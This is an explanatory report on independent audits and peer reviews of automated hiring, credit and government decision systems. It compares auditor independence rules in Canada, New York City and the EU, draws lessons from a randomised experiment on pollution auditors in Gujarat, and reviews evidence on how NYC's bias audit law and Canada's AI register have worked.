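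6. They work through a checklist that covers compliance with the directive, data quality, fairness, privacy, security, model development, risk management, governance, readiness for operation and the handling of change.
7. They write a report that names the reviewers and the model version, and confirms or disputes the level. It separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. Level IV requires at least two independent reports.
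8. The department replies with corrective actions, or with its reasons for rejecting a recommendation. The senior official responsible for the programme considers the report and the reply before launch.
9. The department publishes the report before the system goes into production. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents this, it can publish a plain-language summary and explain why.

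The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The department should start late enough for the reviewers to see a nearly final system, but early enough to fix any problems they find.

The rules on publishing and timing peer reviews were added to the directive later. An earlier review of the directive, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, pointed out that the original rule neither required departments to release any information about a peer review nor set a date for it. A department could have commissioned one after launch and kept the result to itself.

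A remaining weakness of the procedure is that reviewers assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a published review may mean only that an expert read the department's test results and found them convincing. Readers can check the report's methodology to find out whether anyone ran the model.

The other weakness is that the department picks the reviewer and pays any fee. If it decides against publishing the full report, it also produces the summary, though it must consult the reviewer on the wording. The Government of Canada lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest. It advises departments to look outside their own staff, to be wary of reviewing each other's systems in turn, and to pay the reviewer's institution where possible. The reviewer can't stop a launch, but if a department goes ahead despite a major issue, the criticism will usually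 be public.

### How three laws define independence

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" of hiring tools. The city's later rule, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, defines that auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement and lists grounds for disqualification. The European Commission's *Article 31*, the official text of that part of the AI Act, sets out the requirements for notified bodies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU need an audit every year, and Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers their auditors.

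| Question | New York City hiring law | Notified bodies under the AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the auditor have worked on the system? | No, if it used, developed or distributed the tool | No; this also applies to its managers and assessors | No specific rule, but it must have no conflict of interest |
| What ties to the company rule it out? | Employment by the employer or vendor during the audit, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either | Any that compromise its independence of the provider, the provider's competitors or other operators with an economic interest | Any conflict of interest with the platform or connected companies |
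| Can it sell the company other services? | The rule does not mention this | No consultancy that might conflict with its independence | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after |
| How long can it keep the same client? | No limit | No fixed limit | Ten consecutive years |
| Can the fee depend on the result? | The rule does not mention this | Only a general duty of impartiality applies | No |
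| Does an authority approve it first? | No | Yes, a national authority designates it | No |
| Who chooses and pays? | Usually the employer or vendor | The provider, in most cases | The platform |

Suppose a consultancy audits a retailer's hiring tool and also earns a large annual fee for advising the retailer on recruitment. It would probably qualify in New York, because it neither works on the tool nor holds a stake in the company by giving that advice. The Digital Services Act would disqualify a platform's auditor in a similar position if its advice concerned the matters being audited.

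The AI Act has the strictest rules on who may do the work. Its Annex VII also requires a provider that applies to a notified body to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another one. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the provider cannot choose the notified body, because the market surveillance authority takes that role. Otherwise, all three laws let the audited company choose its reviewer.

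The Digital Services Act does the most to make an audit useful once it begins. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer questions. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month from receiving the recommendations to say how it will carry them out, or to justify doing something else.

### Why it matters who chooses and pays

Suppose a lender pays a consultancy €20,000 to review its credit model, and the consultancy hopes for another €60,000 of work over the next few years. If a critical report would cut its chance of getting that work from 80% to 40%, writing one would cost it €24,000 on average (0.4 × €60,000), more than the fee. The consultancy can avoid this loss without lying outright, by accepting a weak explanation, testing an easy sample or describing a major problem as minor.

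Even when every reviewer is honest, the lender can also benefit from choosing among them, because experts often disagree about the same file. Suppose one in three reviewers would pass a particular file. If the lender shows it to three reviewers who judge independently, and publishes only the best result, its chance of getting at least one pass is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence from industries with a longer history of audits. Car owners tended to abandon emissions testing stations that failed their cars. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. In almost 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company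 chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

Most of these studies compared auditors in existing markets, where lenient auditors and bad clients may end up working together for many reasons. A randomised experiment can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of who chose to work with whom.

### The experiment with polluting factories

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the factory hired and paid. The system had several safeguards on paper: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

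Auditors and factories said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. This was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest in the usual system.

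| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Paying the auditor | The plant paid about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work |
| Checking the readings | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks |
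| Rewarding accuracy | No reward | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the readings matched the colleges' |

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings, known as back-checks, at plants in the usual system. These showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, with about 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

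Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the improvement came from better firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of audit readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

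The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from water pollution and the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affected the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

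The dirtiest plants probably responded most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

### What carries over to AI

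A consultancy that reviews credit models has the same reason to please its client as an auditor in Gujarat had. The experiment also shows that certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification may achieve little while the client still chooses and pays the reviewer.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take higher pay without reporting more accurately, and back-checks alone would leave plants free to seek out lenient auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

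Back-checks would work for some parts of an AI review. Two competent people should get the same number when they calculate an impact ratio from the same records, or when they measure the average time underwriters spend on a case. A regulator could have a second reviewer repeat such measurements in a random fifth of all reviews. A reviewer who passed five bad files would then have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one rechecked. The provider would have to preserve the version of the system under review, because otherwise a different result might only reflect an update.

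Judgements, such as whether a residual risk is acceptable, are harder to check. A second reviewer's opinion doesn't establish the right answer, and a bonus for agreement would reward reviewers for guessing what their colleagues will write. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Regulators should therefore agree on criteria and train reviewers before they link pay to accuracy.

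Random assignment would also cost more in AI, because a reviewer may need weeks to understand a bank's data. Auditors in Gujarat used standard methods and visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when it takes time to learn about a client.

The effect on pollution may be the hardest part to reproduce, because it probably depended on a regulator that punished the worst plants. In New York, a hiring tool's poor audit result does not by itself oblige the employer to act, so even if audits became more honest and their figures more accurate, the tools might not become fairer. The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

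### Five ways to appoint a reviewer

The simplest option is for the company to hire a reviewer itself. It can do this now, its staff are more likely to cooperate with someone they invited, and it can fix problems before launch. But the company also controls what the reviewer sees. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA, the audit covered the documentation of just one of its assessments. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

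*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) suggests that contracts often give reviewers too little power. Of the 152 respondents to its survey, 56 had taken part in an AI audit. Among auditors working as contractors, 58% lacked access to data or technical details they needed. Across all types of auditor, 65% said clients would not commit to fixing problems by a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the client never made. A better contract can address these problems. The sample was small and mostly American, however, and the field has grown since.

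A regulator could instead assign the reviewer and pay them from a pool that companies fund. The Gujarat experiment is the best argument for this model. The main objection is that the regulator would need a list of competent reviewers, the power to collect the money and a way to avoid sending a company's secrets to a reviewer who works for its competitor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so lawmakers have had few examples to copy.

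A company can copy part of this model without a new law. The lender could agree with a consumer organisation on a list of five qualified reviewers, let the organisation draw one at random, and deposit the full fee with a third party before work starts.

Public inspectors have no client to lose, and they can have legal powers to enter premises and punish violations. But governments rarely have enough inspectors, and those they have can all miss the same problem for years. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition but did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after *Gender Shades*, an outside project, had exposed them. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

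Raji and colleagues argue that outside researchers, journalists and civil society groups have found many of the most serious known harms from algorithms. They can investigate questions that a company would never pay anyone to ask. They also have a reason to publish their methods, because criticism from the company can help them correct mistakes. Without a legal right of access, however, they have to scrape data or rely on what companies choose to release. Companies have responded to scraping with legal threats, and the data they release can be poor. Social scientists who worked with Facebook, for example, received incomplete data without a clear explanation of the fields.

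The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms for certain kinds of research. The AI Act contains no comparable right for someone who wants to study a retailer's hiring tool. Raji and colleagues also warn against limiting access to academics, who may prefer questions that are new to science over those that matter most to the people affected.

Those people, or advisers who work with them, can take part in the review and point out what a statistician could miss. The main difficulty is turning what they point out into changes. One internal audit lead told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about many "feel-good moments" in design workshops, but had never seen one change a model. Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two linked to documentation that they had done so.

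For a credit or hiring system, a sensible review would combine a paid technical reviewer whom the company did not choose with people from affected groups who help set the questions and see the answers. A regulator would recheck a random sample of the results. Each part would make up for a weakness in another, but the company would have to give up some control before it knew the findings.

### Accrediting the auditors

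Accreditation means that a recognised body confirms an auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems and found some form of accreditation in every one where the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. They prefer accreditation through a professional organisation to government licensing, which would ban anyone without a licence from auditing. Studies of licensing for accountants, dentists and teachers have found little consistent improvement in quality, and licensing tends to reduce the supply of people who can do the job.

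Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes Raji's plan for an independent board that would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits, alongside a national system for reporting incidents. The model is the board the United States created to oversee the auditors of listed companies after the energy firm Enron collapsed. An AI board could require companies to change auditors, punish auditors who break the rules and ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The evidence for changing auditors is mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh view but lacks the previous auditor's knowledge of the client.

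Practitioners have been less enthusiastic about accreditation. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 75 respondents ranked it last among 13 possible priorities for regulation. Accreditation could become a formality, or exclude journalists and community groups that have found serious problems without formal qualifications. But many auditors worried that others in the field did careless work, and only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend a formal system for evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them.

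ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, but not for auditors of particular hiring or credit tools. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published that September, focuses instead on individual professionals. It sets out plans for a group of experts to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for later certification.

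Demand for auditors will grow when Illinois's audit duty for the largest AI developers starts in 2028. Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation will do little to make auditors honest unless somebody rechecks their work. The regulator there could already withdraw auditors' certificates, but it seldom had independent pollution readings to show which auditors deserved to lose theirs.

### Cost, trade secrets and too few reviewers

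Companies have some reason to complain about the cost of audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which listed American companies spent an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron, and they accept that a broad "ethics audit" could be too expensive for a start-up. They mainly propose asking narrower questions. Investigating whether an advertising platform breaks the housing discrimination law costs less than investigating whether there is bias. Regulators can also use complaints and incident reports to decide which systems most need an audit.

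Employers that use the same hiring tool can share the cost of one audit, as NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) allows. Bronson and Millar found that a vendor can spend many hours supplying documents and information for a peer review. They recommend planning for this cost during procurement, so buyers should ask early what the vendor will charge for its time.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that in Gujarat the extra cost was about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution was about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for AI, because it would require estimating how many wrong rejections or other harms the reviews prevent.

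Some companies avoid audits because they would rather not know what an audit would find. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that lawyers discourage audits, since a company that finds discrimination must either fix it or explain later why it did not. Costanza-Chock and colleagues argue that audits should be compulsory, so that companies gain nothing by choosing not to look. In their survey, 95% of respondents supported compulsory audits, although many of them work in the field and might benefit.

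On trade secrets, Raji and colleagues point out that every established audit system they examined gives auditors access to confidential information. This access can be indirect. For its face recognition tests, NIST has companies run their models through a custom interface, so they don't have to hand over the underlying code. The AI Act also requires notified bodies to keep what they learn confidential.

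Industries differ in who can see the results of outside reviews. Many places publish restaurants' hygiene results, but only approved parties can consult the database of airlines' safety audits. Raji and colleagues propose a register of every audit, with summaries for the public or approved readers. In the other survey, 42% of respondents supported publishing everything and 39% supported publishing only key figures. Publishing even the key figures would be an improvement, because only four of the 43 auditors whom the researchers asked for examples linked to any results.

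The shortage of qualified people will take years to fix. Raji and colleagues would open the work to law firms, journalists and public interest groups, with accreditation to maintain standards. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call for more investment in courses, mentoring and tools. Canada's approach helps in the meantime because no single reviewer has to know everything. A statistician and a specialist in benefits law can each review the part they understand and write a joint report.

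### What to put in the contract

A company that commissions a review can use a contract to get many of the protections in these laws and proposals. The table shows possible clauses for the lender, with suggested periods.

| Subject | What the contract could say | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System | The review covers the version that customers will face, with the lender's own cut-off and data | The report describes a different system |
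| Criteria | Both sides agree on the tests, the thresholds and who has to prove what before testing starts | Someone moves the limit after seeing the result |
| Independence | The reviewer discloses all ties to the lender and provider, and sells neither of them related services for 12 months before and after | The reviewer softens the report to win other work |
| Fee | The lender deposits a fixed fee at the start, and the reviewer receives it whatever the verdict | The lender uses payment as pressure |
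| Access | The reviewer can see logs, query the model and interview staff without their managers. The provider agrees to this in its own contract, at a stated price | The provider refuses to help or sends an unexpected bill |
| Samples | The reviewer selects the cases and can repeat any test | The lender supplies only favourable evidence |
| Confidentiality | The reviewer protects personal data and listed trade secrets. The criteria, results and verdict are not confidential | A non-disclosure agreement hides the findings |
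| Corrections | The lender has ten working days to point out factual errors, and the report lists every change it requested | The lender quietly rewrites the conclusions |
| Launch | The lender does not launch until the reviewer confirms that it has fixed each major issue | The review has no effect on the decision |
| Reply | A named executive answers every recommendation within 30 days, with a date for the repair or a reason for refusing | Nobody acts on the report |
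| Publication | The reviewer writes the summary. If the lender has not published it before launch, the reviewer may | The lender publishes only good news |
| Early ending | If either side ends the review early, the reviewer may say so publicly and give the reason | The lender drops a critical reviewer and hires another |
| Records | The reviewer keeps the data, code and notes for five years and shows them to a regulator or second reviewer on request | Nobody can check the reviewer's work |
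| Use of AI | The reviewer discloses which parts of the work an AI model did and how a person checked them | The lender pays for expert judgement and gets unchecked output |

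## What happened where assessments and outside audits were required

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require outside bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers found few published audits. The city found one problem in a set of audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Canada has required federal departments to assess their automated decision systems since 2019. Its immigration department published its assessment of a visa tool but left out much of what applicants go through. Nobody has compared outcomes with and without these requirements in either place, so it is not known whether they made decisions fairer.

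### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers, drawn at random from those that had hired recent Cornell graduates or ranked among the top internship providers. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants about the tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

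Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The others may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only employers that use a certain kind of tool, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 14 employers used a covered tool, but 10% if 140 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the organisations that comply but not the ones that don't.

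The number of covered employers is especially hard to guess because the city's definition depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's score, which nobody outside the company can see. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the retailer gives the software's ranking 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's reading of the CV and a phone call 30% each, the tool is covered. If the retailer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the same software is no longer covered, though it may still lead to many of the same applicants being rejected.

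Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing. Only some of them would be breaches.

| Why an outsider finds no audit or notice | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
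| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, the law allows this |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

The magazine publisher Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the search had not found. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

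The law was also meant to help applicants decide whether to apply. On average, the students clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Although the students had been trained to recognise audits, only 31% of the documents they identified as audits were audits. An ordinary applicant with 20 jobs to apply for is unlikely to search for these documents.

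Applicants are nevertheless the city's main source of leads. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the enforcing agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But a rejected applicant who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool, so an employer that skips both the audit and the notice is harder to catch than one that skips only the audit.

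### Why an employer might hide a bad result

The reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Perhaps the tools were mostly fair, but the researchers suspect that employers with poor results kept them private. In a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many, if not most, hiring tools have ratios below 0.8. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer had removed a report with low ratios in two demographic categories before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

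The law gives employers a reason not to publish a low ratio. A low ratio is not itself a violation, but publishing it could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day.

Suppose the retailer's lawyers see a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine if it hides its ratio of 0.73, an expected cost of $1,000. If publishing the ratio would add one percentage point to the chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case, the expected cost of publishing is $20,000. Publishing would be cheaper only if the city raised the chance of a fine above 20%. These numbers are invented, but employers' lawyers presumably make similar comparisons.

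### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. The organisations included about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

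In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable to the other study's nine ratios in 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. One audit can report dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it among the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

The ratios themselves were often unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that everyone with missing information belonged to the group in question:

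lowest possible rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 190 of 500 women (38%), so the published ratio for women is 0.95. Another 100 applicants did not give their sex. If all 100 were women, the ratio would be 1.21 if the tool selected them all, and 0.79 if it rejected them all, because the women's rate would fall to 190 / 600, or 31.7%. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the real audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they supposed instead that these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

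The city also allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too little data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. With enough made-up applicants, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the tool scores real people.

More than half of the audits also contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the comparison is with the most-selected group. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared some of the same results for HireVue's tools. The city allows employers to pool data, but readers often can't tell how much of a pooled report describes the employer that posted it. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which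 that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

Even a correctly calculated audit result can depend heavily on which scores the auditor counts as selection. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When a 4 also counted, white applicants did better, and when a 3 counted too, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise and the model is now old, but an auditor of any scoring tool has to make the same choice.

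Combining different jobs can hide a problem too. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. To see one way this could happen, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each apply for checkout jobs. The software selects 40 men and 20 women for the warehouse, and 20 men and 40 women for the checkouts. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the combined ratio is 1.0 because the software selected 60 of the 200 men and 60 of the 200 women.

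Yearly audits could in principle show whether tools were improving. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have stopped auditing it. Several employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one. Few reports gave a version number, so even where two years of results survived, readers couldn't be sure both described the same software.

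### What the state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a report on DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP's system was "ineffective". According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

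The 17 potential violations do not necessarily involve 17 of the 32 companies, because one company could account for several. They concern the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Companies that had posted nothing were not on those lists, so the review could not show how many of them should have posted an audit.

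The gap between one and 17 partly reflects unreliable review, since both teams read the same documents. DCWP's reviewers did not use the agency's own enforcement workbook or ask the city's technology office for help, so a better procedure would probably have narrowed the gap. Some difference might have remained, because the Comptroller's staff were looking for failures by the agency and may have counted doubtful cases. Settling which team was right would require a full investigation of the 17 cases.

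The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

In its reply, DCWP said it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But a small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because three in four test calls to the helpline did not reach DCWP and most applicants can't tell whether a tool was used.

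DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it may look at some. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement if the agency keeps its promises. Their employer, DCI Consulting, would gain from stricter enforcement because it sells these audits, and it produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

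Counting the accepted recommendations understates the importance of the agency's refusal to look for violations proactively. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it. An employer that has wrongly decided the law does not apply to it tells its applicants nothing, so a better helpline will not reveal the violation.

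### Enforcement since the state audit

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025. The Comptroller's office described such actions as rare and found that DCWP had not followed up to make sure companies fixed the problems.

DCWP's enforcement has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November. The agency has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine has outlined an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation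 and protections* (2026). However, no fine under the hiring law appears to have become public by early December 2026.

Other states have chosen different combinations of duties. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI for purposes the law covers. In June, the state postponed its detailed rules on those notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits. It also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging discrimination claims.

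Connecticut's last provision could lead the retailer's lawyers to weigh testing differently. A test result in New York is mostly a source of legal risk, but a company in Connecticut that tests its software and fixes what it finds will have something useful to show a judge. It will still have little reason to tell applicants about the result, so the public may learn less than it does from New York's incomplete audits.

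### Canada's register and its visa tool

In November 2025, the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems across federal departments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies. The directive on automated decisions covers only systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so many of the 409 would not need an impact assessment. A translation tool for internal emails, for example, would normally be exempt.

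The register is therefore a poor basis for calculating compliance. The fields that Das and colleagues list cover each system's purpose, users, status, developer, data sources and results, but not its impact level or whether it has had an assessment or a peer review. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would understate departments' compliance, just as dividing New York's audits by all employers understates compliance there.

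The study found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but these can still affect the public. For example, a tool that ranks benefit claims affects claimants even if only officials use it. Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as reliable equipment and includes little about the judgement and training that staff need to use it. They examined the wording of the entries, not the systems, so missing information may reflect a badly designed form more than a badly run system.

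Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how it processes them. The department published its impact assessment of the software together with a peer review by the National Research Council. The council is a federal research body, so the reviewer was independent of the department but not of the government.

Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these documents with discussions among visa applicants on the website Reddit. They found three gaps:

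- The documents emphasise transparency, but applicants could not find out how officials judged their cases. They pieced together theories by comparing results with strangers.
- The documents describe one procedure with the same safeguards for everyone, but applicants' experiences depended on where they came from and their position in the wider system of borders and visas.
- Applicants experienced waiting and uncertainty as serious burdens in themselves, and the assessment did not adequately capture this.

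The questionnaire's fixed options probably contributed to the third gap. The form includes a question about how long the effects of a decision last, but delay can also cause harm, as when someone misses a parent's funeral while waiting for a visa that the department eventually grants. A department could answer every question honestly without mentioning that harm.

The Reddit discussions cannot show that the software caused any of these problems, so the study is better evidence of what the assessment omitted than of the software's effects. The discussions covered immigration procedures in general, and people whose applications go smoothly have less reason to post. The software may even have shortened the average wait.

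Canada also has a problem with coverage, as a dispute over another tool shows. Since 2018, the immigration department has used Chinook, which condenses visa files into short summaries to help officers decide faster. Immigration lawyers, who had to infer the problem from refusal letters, complained that refusals had become generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence applicants had sent. The department replied that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not an AI system and does not make decisions. Whether or not that is right, how the department describes a tool affects how much scrutiny it is likely to get.

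### Do organisations turn these duties into forms?

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst offered an explanation for such results in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), before New York's law took effect. He argued that regulators have to rely on companies to assess their own systems because only the companies have the necessary information. This lets companies interpret the duty in ways that serve their own interests, such as avoiding liability and making a profit. Selbst therefore expected that it would be hard, at least at first, to use assessments to make companies prevent harm early in a project.

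But he still saw value in assessments. Their second purpose is to create records that regulators and researchers can learn from, and this can succeed even when many companies comply poorly. He also thought that repeated assessments could gradually lead engineers to treat documenting social effects as a normal part of their work.

New York's experience fits the first part of this argument well. Employers used the freedom the law gave them, and those with bad results had good reasons to stay silent. But some audits may be missing because the law did not require them. Of 26 employers, 23 say the law does not apply to them, and many may be right, since the city chose a narrow definition. The city also set no minimum ratio and rarely checked compliance. A law with a wider scope and regular inspections might have led the same companies to behave differently.

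Selbst's point about interests seems too narrow for public bodies. The Canadian government department had no profits to protect, but its visa assessment still reflected what it could easily document and missed what mattered to applicants. A department can produce an unhelpful assessment by answering the form's questions from the point of view of the people who run the system.

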